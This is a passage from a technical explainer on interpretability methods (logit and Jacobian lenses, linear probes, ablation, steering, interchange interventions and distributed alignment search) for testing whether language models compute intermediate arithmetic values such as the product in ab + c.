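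At the last token of the prompt, none of the three numbers (21, 42 and 49) was visible in roughly the first third of the network. All three then rose in the rankings together until they separated around layer 71, with the network's layers scaled from 0 to 100. The number 21 reached first place, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that interventions on the activations confirmed this order.

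That is good evidence that the model computes the product before the sum. The reported ranks come from the end of the prompt, though, and the evidence would be stronger if 42 appeared at the second plus sign, before the model had received the 7. The joint rise also suggests that the steps overlap somewhat, rather than each starting when the last has finished.

Another of their examples has the same form, with a and b both equal to 3 and c equal to −2. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" at later layers and "seven" later still. The model may have memorized that three squared is nine, but "nine" still appeared before "seven".

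The logit lens may also have missed intermediates in some of the "direct" cases in Khandelwal and Pavlick's study. On a set of prompts about the order of operations, the Jacobian lens recovered known intermediates substantially more often than the logit lens did. But Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with another readout method and with interventions, so missed intermediates probably don't explain all of their direct cases.

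When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the Jacobian lens directions of two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", the model changed its stated number of legs from 8 to 6. Exchanges between number words often failed. Either the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere in its activations, or the lens directions for number words don't match the ones it uses to calculate. The lens may then show a trace of the calculation without showing the numbers that later layers use. Still, Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that removing the most active lens directions reduced multi-step reasoning performance to near zero while the model continued to write fluently.

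### Four stages of addition

Evidence from probes alone is harder to interpret. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) fitted linear probes to each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 123 + 456 =". Using these probes and the logit lens, Yan divided the computation into four stages.

| Stage | What Yan could read | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problem | Whether it is a + b, b + a or a + a | Near 100% by layer 14 |
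| Core calculation | The sum, and whether each column carries | Near 100% by layer 19 |
| Digits of the result | Hundreds, tens and units separately | High and stable after layer 28 |
| Output | The answer ranks first in the logit lens | First happens at layers 23 to 31 |

Yan describes this as a hierarchical process, but the carries and the sum became fully readable at about the same layer, so these probes don't show that the model computes the carries first. The boundary between the second and third stages is also doubtful. To test for the sum, Yan had the probe choose among ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. A probe that succeeds at layer 19 has therefore already read the units digit, which supposedly belongs to a later stage. The difference between the stages may come largely from the difficulty of the test sets.

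Informal experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, on problems such as 7 × 24 = 168, show that when a model appears to calculate a product depends heavily on the tool used to detect it. At layer 20, a linear probe predicted the next output digit correctly 50.8% of the time, and the correct digit was among its top three predictions 90% of the time. This may not be evidence of a half-finished multiplication, because the probe was about as confident at layer 5, where the model had probably not begun to multiply. Attention may already have copied the input digits to that position by then, and a probe can learn to predict the output digit from them, in which case the probe would be doing part of the calculation itself.

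Replacing the activations at layer 20 with ones from problems with a different answer had little effect on the output. The effect grew from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24, where the logit lens had barely begun to show the answer. So the probe placed the answer at too early a layer, and the logit lens placed it too late. If a probe for the product succeeds at layer 10 and the logit lens shows the sum at layer 25, we can't conclude from the gap that the model multiplied first.

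### A sum before the calendar wraps round

Calendar questions are useful because their second step is nonlinear. To find the month six months after August, we can add 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14, then subtract 12 to get 2, or February. Moving one month later usually raises the month number by 1, but moving from December to January lowers it by 11. No weighted sum of the inputs behaves like that, so a linear probe that predicts the month number won't automatically get February from a layer that holds 14.

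A model could also answer without forming 14. Language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, and small networks trained on modular addition can add by rotation. Llama could start at August and rotate halfway round the circle to reach February.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the time questions. At the last token of the prompt, the researchers found small sets of directions that hold the starting month, the offset and the result. They trained each set so that swapping its contents between prompts changed the answer as expected.

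Swapping the starting month worked almost perfectly just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the result worked. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs at that layer.

The remaining question was whether the result at this point is 14 or February. Feucht and colleagues moved it between calendar questions and ordinary additions:

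- **From addition to months.** They took the result from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months. The model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. The same exchange worked at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of calendar question.
- **From months to addition.** They took the result from "six months after August" and put it into an addition. The model then wrote the ordinary sum, 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month.

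The exchange into addition also distinguished between sums that give the same month. Both 3 and 15 stand for March, but the model wrote 3 for the first and 15 for the second. If layer 18 had already reduced the sum modulo 12, the two would have looked the same.

The model's mistakes also suggest that it computes an ordinary sum first. It gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but when Feucht and colleagues moved the result of such questions into an addition, the model gave the correct ordinary sum in 63% of cases. In this example the sum is 30, because October is month 10. In those cases the model had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into the right month. These mistakes are more informative than correct answers because they separate the two steps.

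A linear probe for 14 would have been weak evidence by itself, since 6 + 8 is a weighted sum of the inputs. Feucht and colleagues instead probed for periodic functions of the sum, which are a different matter. For a period of 10,

cos(2π(a + b)/10) = cos(2πa/10) cos(2πb/10) − sin(2πa/10) sin(2πb/10)

so a network that stores numbers on circles has to multiply in order to add. The MLP units in Llama are well suited to this, because each one multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth curve. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 such units at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP units.

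The probes recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal addition, but not a period of 12. A circle representing the resulting month appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25. Changing the periodic functions of the sum also changed the calendar answers, but only when the researchers scaled those functions to ten times their normal size, so later layers may also use other information.

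There is strong evidence for an ordinary sum at layer 18, but this sum corresponds to the total, ab + c, in a remainder task, not to the product ab.

### Products inside a multiplication

Multiplying a two-digit number by a single digit involves a calculation of the form ab + c. For 47 × 6, we multiply 7 × 6 = 42, write the 2 and carry the 4. Then 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, so the answer is 282. In an appendix to their study of Gemma4-12B-it, Juan and colleagues looked for the equivalents of 42 and 28 in a thousand such problems. They did not look for the equivalent of 24, the product of 4 and 6 before the carry is added.

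The rough size of the answer became readable first. A probe for the exact answer improved sharply around layer 35 of 48. Juan and colleagues then swapped activations between problems to see which quantities affected the output, and where. The effect of the units product, 42 in the example, peaked around layer 36. The effect of the other quantity, 28, was weaker but lasted through the later layers. The intermediate quantities and the final product all affected the written answer less than results do in addition and subtraction.

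The directions also changed with depth, so a set that held the units product at layer 36 gradually stopped matching the ones that mattered in later layers. A researcher who looks for a product at only one layer, or along one fixed direction, could easily miss it. Juan and colleagues conclude that multiplication passes through "a connected but evolving family of intermediate numerical states".

The units product, 42, makes a better test than the 28. In every problem in the set, the quantity corresponding to 28 is the answer without its last digit, as 28 is for 282. Since the model writes its answer from left to right, an intervention that finds 28 may have found the beginning of the answer rather than the result of a separate step. The 42 shares only its last digit with the answer, so its 4 is harder to explain as part of the answer. However, the effect of intervening on the 42 peaked at about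 the depth where the exact answer became readable, which gives no clear sign that the model finished the units product first.

Related quantities cause the same difficulty in other models. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B add and multiply numbers of up to two digits. They examined 108 quantities, including partial products, carries and digits, at five layers of each model. In 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity, the average activations varied with the quantity more than chance would explain. This is a weak test, and the directions for different quantities overlapped heavily.

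In 23 × 17 = 391, for instance, the units product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for any of these three quantities may therefore be detecting another. To address this, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and checked whether the geometric shape the activations had traced became clearer. It did in only 19% of 1,330 cases. Partial products sometimes passed this test, but carries and answer digits never did.

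Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all of their tests, which also required a clear shape and an effect on the output. This number may undercount the intermediate values that the models use. A quantity can fail because others on the list determine it. For example, the units product determines the carry, so the carry can fail even if the model computes and uses both. The study also looked only at the equals sign, and a model may compute a product at an earlier token.

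### When the model can write the step down

A model that writes out its working has less need to compute intermediate values in advance. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* tested nine models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt included three worked examples showing how to write the steps. The researchers probed every layer and token position for the value of each variable, and tested the probes on equations not used to fit them.

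| Variable | Best probe accuracy while the model receives the problem | Best accuracy while it writes |
|---|---|---|
| B, the intermediate value | 29% to 67%, depending on the model | 95% to 100% |
| A, the answer | 18% to 26% | 93% to 100% |

For six of the nine models, the early accuracy for A was 17.8% or 17.9%, which looks like the score for always guessing the most common digit. So the models hadn't formed the answer before they began to write, at least not in a form that a linear probe could find. Probes could partly read the intermediate value, B. B is not a fixed weighted sum of its two numbers, since the equations could contain either a plus or a minus, but a probe could still have predicted some of its values from copies of the inputs.

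Some problems also included an equation the model didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5. The probe for C never got above 44%, and the paper suggests the models may avoid unnecessary calculations. But the written solutions also leave out C, so the comparison can't show whether the model represents a value because it needs it or because it is about to write it.

Changing the activations at the written steps could change the final answer, while changing those at the original problem did not. This is consistent with the model calculating as it writes. The same model might still be able to compute B without writing it down if it had to answer at once, as Opus 4.5 did with (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

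Writing out the steps seems to help models combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model that could do both steps separately still failed to combine them. On four of their tasks, including (x + 100) × 2, GPT-4o failed 49% of the time and o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed 18% of the time. Both models are now old, and they differ in more than whether they reason first.

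Finding an intermediate value inside a model is much weaker evidence that the model computed it internally if the value is already in the text. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Qwen3-8B calculates 62 × 79 by writing the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, and then adds them to get 4858 instead of 4898. A probe that found 558 during the addition might only have found a copy of the written number.

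The same caution applies to experiments that replay written reasoning. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a fine-tuned model received its own earlier reasoning on 100 additions. It answered 89% correctly with the complete reasoning, but only 19% with the first two-thirds. The text affects the answer, but the last third may already state the sum, in which case the model only has to copy it.

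## Does the network use the product that a probe can read?

Adding one unit to the mixed network can make the product p = ab readable without changing how the network computes its answer. Suppose we add a fifth hidden unit that holds a copy of c and has a readout weight of zero. For the inputs (2, 3, 4), the original four units still combine to give y = 10, and the new unit holds 4. A linear probe can now recover the product exactly as y − c, which is 6. If a researcher changes the copy from 4 to 7, the probe's prediction falls from 6 to 3, but the network still outputs 10.

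*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in trained models. It splits a model's activations into many features and compares the ones a probe relies on with the ones the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour. Removing features that mattered to both flipped the model's output much more often.

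To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers change the network's activations and observe the output. They can remove information from the activations (ablation), push them in a chosen direction (steering), or replace them with values from a different input (an interchange intervention, or swap).

### Removing information

Ablation replaces part of a network's activations with values that don't depend on the current input. If the output gets worse, the network probably needed something in that part.

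The size of the effect depends on the values that replace the units' activations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that researchers often leave this choice implicit. In the separated network, two of the four units supply the product. Setting both to zero for the input (2, 3, 4) gives an output of 4, the value of c. Setting them to their averages over random digits from 0 to 9 gives 24.25, which is c plus 20.25, the average product of two such digits. Either result shows that the output depends on these units, but doesn't show what the units represent.

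Ablation can also miss a quantity that the network stores twice. Suppose a network for positive numbers keeps two copies of the product and uses the larger one. For (2, 3, 4), setting one copy to zero leaves the answer at 10, but replacing it with 12 changes the answer to 16. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for models that make a decision. If several parts each carry enough information to flip the decision, replacing any one of them can flip it even when removing any one does not.

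In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined ablation with linear probes. They fitted a probe for some property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how much worse the network did at its own task. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

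They tried this on the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words. In the results below, BERT could see the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
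| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's last layer seems to use parts of speech but not the starts of phrases, although a probe could read both. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrases in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was not correlated with importance for the task. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because deleting 738 random directions hurt performance nearly as much.

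The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so later layers can sometimes rebuild the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

In the original mixed network for ab + c, with standard normal inputs, the best linear probe for ab outputs (ab + c)/2, which is half the network's answer. Deleting the probe's direction therefore makes the network output 0 for every input. A researcher might conclude from this that the network depends on a stored product, even though it doesn't store one.

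Elazar and colleagues used another control that would reveal the mistake. They gave the deleted property back to the network as an extra input, retrained the layers after the deletion, and checked whether performance recovered. Giving ab back to the mixed network would raise its output's R² only to 0.5, because the deletion also removed c.

### Pushing along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of some direction, often the probe's own, to the activations. If the output changes by the amount the arithmetic predicts, the direction influences the answer.

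For ab + c, steering can't show whether a researcher has changed the product or the answer. If ab = 6 and c = 4, adding 2 to either the product or the answer changes the output from 10 to 12. More generally, adding d to either quantity adds d to the output, so a researcher who seems to have steered the product may have steered the answer instead.

*Sketchpad* (2026) steered the answers of a small vision-language model that does arithmetic in single steps. The researchers shifted its activations by the average difference between those for two outputs. Doing this after layer 20 changed the output to the intended one in all 80 multiplication steps they tried, but doing it after layer 19 changed none. With the logit lens, the correct output also typically ranked first from layer 20 onward. Both methods located the output of a step rather than an intermediate quantity.

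Steering a carry was less successful in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The researchers found the direction that best predicted an incoming carry, then moved the activations along it to the average position for the opposite carry. Across 73 problems, this shift favoured the answer with the changed carry no more than shifts of the same size in random directions did. The researchers note that the carry may still be present and used, since they changed only one direction at one token and one layer.

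### Swapping one quantity

Researchers can test a more specific prediction with an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines the method and credits it to work by Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and 2021. Researchers run the network on a source input and record part of its activations. They then run it on a base input, replace the same part with the recorded values, and let the network finish the calculation.

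Suppose the base input is (2, 3, 4), with the answer 10, and the source input is (5, 1, 7), with the answer 12. The output after the swap depends on what the swapped part represents.

| What the part carries | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The product, p | 5 + 4 | 9 |
| The answer, y | 12 | 12 |
| a | 5 × 3 + 4 | 19 |
| b | 2 × 1 + 4 | 6 |
| c | 2 × 3 + 7 | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 2 × 3 + 4 | 10 |

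In the separated network, swapping the two units that supply the product replaces 25 and 1 with 36 and 16. The output becomes (36 − 16 + 25 − 9)/4 = 9, which is correct. In the mixed network, swapping any selection of the four units fails to give 9 for this pair of inputs.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same reasoning to look for carries. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 = 42, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47 = 77, which doesn't. Swapping only the carry should give 32. Copying the tens digit of the source's answer would give 72, so a model that answers 32 has not just copied part of that answer. The benchmark scores a proposed location for the carry by the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

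### What the right output leaves open

One successful swap doesn't show that the swapped part carries the product, because other explanations can predict the same number. In the example above, swapping a part that carries both b and c would also give 9, since 2 × 1 + 7 = 9. If the source is (5, 1, 8) instead, swapping the product still gives 9, but swapping b and c gives 2 × 1 + 8 = 10.

Swapping in activations from more sources can't distinguish a part of the network that carries the product ab from one that carries both a and b. The correct output depends on a and b only through ab, so swapping the pair always has the same effect as swapping the product. In Bai and colleagues' multiplication model, for example, first-layer heads gather pairs of digits, so a swap there could change the output correctly before the network has multiplied anything.

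The researcher therefore has to look at the activations themselves. The pairs (2, 6), (3, 4) and (1, 12) all have the product 12, so a part that carries only the product should take the same value for all three. The two product units of the separated network fail this check:

| a, b | (a + b)² | (a − b)² | Difference divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6 | 64 | 16 | 12 |
| 3, 4 | 49 | 1 | 12 |
| 1, 12 | 169 | 121 | 12 |

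The two units together still distinguish the pairs. Only the difference between them isolates the product, so the researcher should swap that difference. The other information in the units does not affect the output.

The result of swapping along a probe's direction can also depend on the scale of a unit the network doesn't use. In the mixed network with the unused copy of c, the probe's direction involves both the copy and the units that produce the answer. Suppose a researcher replaces the base's position along that direction with the source's, so that the probe's prediction changes from 6 to 5. The output falls from 10 to 9.8, a fifth of the expected change. If the unused unit holds 10c instead of c, the output falls to 9.04, which most people would count as a success.

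Like linear probes, swaps along freely chosen directions can't distinguish a layer that holds the product and c from one that holds the answer y and an unused c. In the second case, the swap changes y − c mainly by changing y, and the network doesn't add c to a stored product. It helps to make the swap where the answer can't exist yet, such as at the plus sign in "2 × 3 + 4 =", before the network has read the 4.

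### A readable quotient that the output positions did not receive

Darade and Thorat's base-conversion experiment shows how far probes and swaps can disagree in a trained network. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right. The textbook formula is

answer = ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B

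where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. If N is 100, B is 16 and D is 1, then 100/16 = 6.25, which rounds down to 6, and the remainder is also 6. On combinations of N and B that were not in the training data, the transformers gave the right answer 99.83% of the time on average.

The formula has two obvious intermediate quantities, the power Bᴰ and the quotient N/Bᴰ. Linear probes could read both at the token for D, which follows N and B in the prompt.

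| Quantity | Best R² at the token for D | R² from the raw N, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 1.00, at layer 0 | 0.25 |
| N/Bᴰ | 0.96, at layer 2 | 0.50 |

Probes on untrained copies already did well. Training closed 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for the power at layer 0, but at most about a third of the gap for the quotient at any layer. Even so, these results would have been fairly good evidence for a step-by-step calculation.

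To test whether the answer depended on these quantities, Darade and Thorat first stopped the two positions that produce the answer from attending to the token for D.

| Layers at which they blocked attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.1% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.9% |
| All | 32.1% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1% |

The output positions relied mostly on information they received from the token for D in the early layers. But the quotient was already quite readable at that token in those layers, so the ablations could not show whether that information was the quotient or just the value of D.

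To test whether the network uses the product, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions received from the token for D, at every layer, with the corresponding values from a donor prompt. Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one of N, B and D. The middle columns below show the predictions for an original prompt with N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, whose answer is 6. The last column gives the results over all the prompts tested.

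| Donor | Prediction if the quotient passes | Prediction if only D passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 200 | 12 | 6 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| B = 30 | 3 | 6 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| D = 0 | 4 | 4 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

The probes were right that this token's activations contained the quotient and the power, but the output positions used the value of D from this token instead. If the output positions had used the quotient or the power from there, changing B should have changed many of the answers.

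Darade and Thorat acknowledge that they isolated one route to the answer and did not fully work out what happens at the output positions. They also searched for small sets of attention connections that would be enough for the task. The sets they found kept about 20% of the connections and still gave 93.4% accuracy, with N, B and D reaching the output positions by mostly separate routes. The transformers may still compute the quotient once all three arrive. The experiment shows only that the token where a probe reads the quotient best doesn't supply it.

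### How far probes and interventions agree

Transformers trained on the board game Othello use information about the board that a probe can read. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on sequences of moves from Othello and from variants with different rules. The models' input included no boards, but linear probes could read from the activations whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When the researchers added a probe's direction to the activations to flip or remove a piece, the model's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. This confirmed earlier work on standard Othello.

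Like the product, the board is an intermediate quantity that the model neither receives nor outputs. Steering is more informative here than for ab + c, because changing a piece can make some moves legal and others illegal, and a researcher can check for that specific pattern. In ab + c, shifting the product and shifting the answer both change the same single number. However, the intervention changed all eight layers at once, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge may have been more than necessary.

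In networks trained on calculations closer to ab + c, the agreement is only partial. Zhou and colleagues trained ReLU networks on functions that combine eight inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each combination is the sum of a function of one value, a function of the other, and a product of two such functions. To test whether the networks used the intermediate values, they applied distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap so that the output changes as the formula predicts.

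In the first hidden layer, linear probes for the four pair results had R² values of 0.79 to 0.83. The outputs after swaps matched the formula's predictions less well, with R² values of 0.33 to 0.41. These lower values don't necessarily mean that the networks make little use of the pair results, because R² after swaps was only 0.55 to 0.63 even in comparison networks whose connections followed the steps of the formula. Zhou and colleagues also note that their method can miss nonlinear or overlapping representations.

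A poor result may also be due to the probe. Emneby and colleagues tested their birth-year probes on Llama-2-7B by replacing a base person's activation along the probe's direction with a source person's. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, the predicted decade should have moved towards the 1980s.

| Direction used for the swap | Mean squared error, in decades squared |
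|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 13.7 |
| Penalised probe | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 6.4 |

The error was also 13.7 without any swap, so the unpenalised probe's direction had no useful effect. The penalised probe did nearly as well as the direction trained for the purpose. Anyone who had tested only the unpenalised probe might have concluded that the model doesn't use birth years in a linear form.

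A network's answer can also depend on parts from which a probe reads little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the object tokens influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from these tokens, but changing them had little effect on the answer. Testing only the places where a probe reads the product best could therefore miss the places that affect the answer.

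### Do interventions create unnatural states?

All these methods may put a network into states that no real input produces. If the output then changes, the change may reflect how the network reacts to damage rather than how it normally calculates. Darade and Thorat raise this concern about their own ablations and give it as a reason for adding the swaps.

Researchers can test whether removing a direction from a network's activations harms a specific ability or just damages the network in general. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed one direction from the activations of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. The model's accuracy on navigation problems written in words fell by 27.6 percentage points, while its accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. Removing other directions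 that made up a similar amount of the activations' total size did not have this selective effect, so general damage seems an unlikely explanation.

Swaps can combine values that really occurred into activations that never occur. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the horizontal position from (1, 0) and the vertical position from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found similar departures from normal activations with several common methods, including distributed alignment search.

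Some of these departures are harmless. For example, changing only the unused copy of c creates a combination that no input would produce, but this does not affect the output. A departure is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive.

The separated network can illustrate this if a and b are always positive. Then (a + b)² is always larger than (a − b)², so an extra unit that computes ReLU((a − b)² − (a + b)²) stays at zero for every actual input. If a researcher takes (a + b)² = 4 from the pair (1, 1) and puts it into the calculation for (9, 1), where (a − b)² = 64, the extra unit rises to 60 and can change the output, which it never does in normal use.

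In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted silent pathways of this kind in four language models to see whether swaps would activate them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they trained swap directions on models whose planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range. Between 81% and 100% of the successful swaps depended mainly on those pathways. Measuring how far the swapped activations were from their nearest normal neighbours did not identify these false successes.

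Such cases appear to be much rarer in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only among swaps that Liu and Chen deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures may be too low, because their method could not reliably detect pathways in which every unit stayed within its normal range.

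This objection does little to weaken Darade and Thorat's negative results. Putting values from a different N or B into the route may well have created an unnatural combination, but the transformers still gave the original answer every time.

For ab + c, a researcher can often check a swap against a real input. If the swap takes the product from (5, 1, 7) and leaves c at 4, the network should output 9, the answer for (5, 1, 4). In the separated network, swapping both product units produces exactly the activations of that input. In a larger network, the later layers' activations after the swap should at least be similar to those on the real input, except for any copies of a, b and the original answer that the swap left in place.

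## What would justify calling the computation hierarchical?

A network that computes ab + c hierarchically first forms the product, p = ab, and then adds c to get y = p + c. One successful swap supports part of the claim that a network does this, for one place in the network and one pair of inputs. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a whole network to match a whole algorithm.

### Matching a network with an algorithm

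The algorithm takes three inputs and has an intermediate variable p and an output y. To compare it with a network, a researcher proposes an alignment, which assigns p to some part of the network and gives a rule for translating the activations there into a value of p. In the separated network, p is assigned to the difference h₁ − h₂, and the rule is to divide that difference by 4.

The alignment is exact if, for every input, each intervention on the network gives the same output as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. For (2, 3, 4), h₁ − h₂ is 24, which translates into p = 6. If a researcher changes the difference to 20, the network outputs 9. Changing p to 20/4 = 5 in the algorithm also gives 5 + 4 = 9. *Causal Abstraction* calls the algorithm a faithful simplification of the network when the alignment is exact.

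Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

Like a probe's score, this accuracy needs a baseline. Suppose a, b and c are random digits from 0 to 9. If we swap a part that the network doesn't use, its output will still match the algorithm's 5.7% of the time, because the two inputs sometimes have the same product. If we swap the whole answer, the outputs will match 10% of the time, when the two inputs have the same c. On a task with true-or-false answers, chance can give about 50%. For continuous outputs, exact agreement is too strict, and an R² like the one Zhou and colleagues reported is more suitable.

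### Learning which directions to swap

Researchers can easily miss a correct alignment if they look only at individual units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network for "P AND Q", where true is 1 and false is 0. Its two hidden units are

- h₁ = P cos 20° − Q sin 20°
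- h₂ = P sin 20° + Q cos 20°

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer in all four cases.

Copying P from the source (true, true) into the base (false, true) changes the algorithm's answer to "true". In the network, swapping h₁ only raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60. Adding the base's h₂ of 0.94 gives 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If the researcher first rotates the two activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are P and Q, and swapping the first one changes the network's output to "true", matching the algorithm.

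Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations with the same matrix R.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the source.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error.

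The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher chooses the layer and k, the number of directions to swap.

In the separated network, R can make one coordinate proportional to h₁ − h₂, so that every swap of that coordinate gives the right output. No R can do this in the hidden layer of the mixed network. That network's output is a weighted sum of its four hidden units, so an exact match would require some weighted sum of those units to equal ab, and none does. For standard normal inputs, the best rotation accounts for only 12.5% of the variance in the output changes that the algorithm predicts. The best linear probe reaches 50% because it can predict half of the answer, whereas a swap along the answer's direction has to replace all of it.

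### Two comparisons and then a third

Geiger and colleagues tested their method on hierarchical equality, (a = b) = (c = d), where the letters now stand for objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, but (A, B, C, C) is false. The step-by-step solution checks whether a = b and whether c = d, then compares the two results.

The researchers trained a ReLU network with three layers of 16 units each, and it solved the task perfectly. They then looked for both comparisons in each layer.

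| Search method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying groups of neighbouring units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Units closest to the learned directions | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Learned directions, eight for each comparison | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The learned directions predicted every swap in the first layer, where the search over units did little better than chance. These scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three runs and was measured on the swaps used in fitting. But the gap is large, which suggests that the network forms both comparisons early and spreads them across its units.

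An informal search for these comparisons, which used a similar network, four directions per comparison and a slightly different method, found none. This raised the possibility that networks compute the answer without these intermediate steps. But after a change of activation function, the same kind of search sometimes failed even on the network's inputs, which contain enough information to make the comparison. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network skips a step.

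A perfect swap accuracy can also be misleading. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". At layer 9, they found 256 directions that seemed to carry the relation between the two words, with a swap accuracy of 1.00. But a second search within those directions split them almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the model had stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them.

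Trying to split the first comparison in the equality network in the same way gave an accuracy of 0.51, no better than chance. That network had computed the comparison itself rather than only storing its inputs. Trying to split the product would be similarly useful for ab + c, because swaps alone can't distinguish a stored product from a stored pair of factors.

### Can a search create what it finds?

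Intervening along a learned direction can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units (h₁, h₂, h₃) have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero.

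Suppose the base is 3 and the source is 5. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two units changes the activations from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 + 3 = 5, the same as if the input had been replaced with 5. But the network normally computes its output through h₃, which the swap did not change.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the swaps were meant to make it choose the wrong name. The table gives the average drop in the model's preference for the right name. A drop of more than 100% means the preference reversed.

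| What they swapped | Drop in preference |
|---|---|
| Learned direction in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
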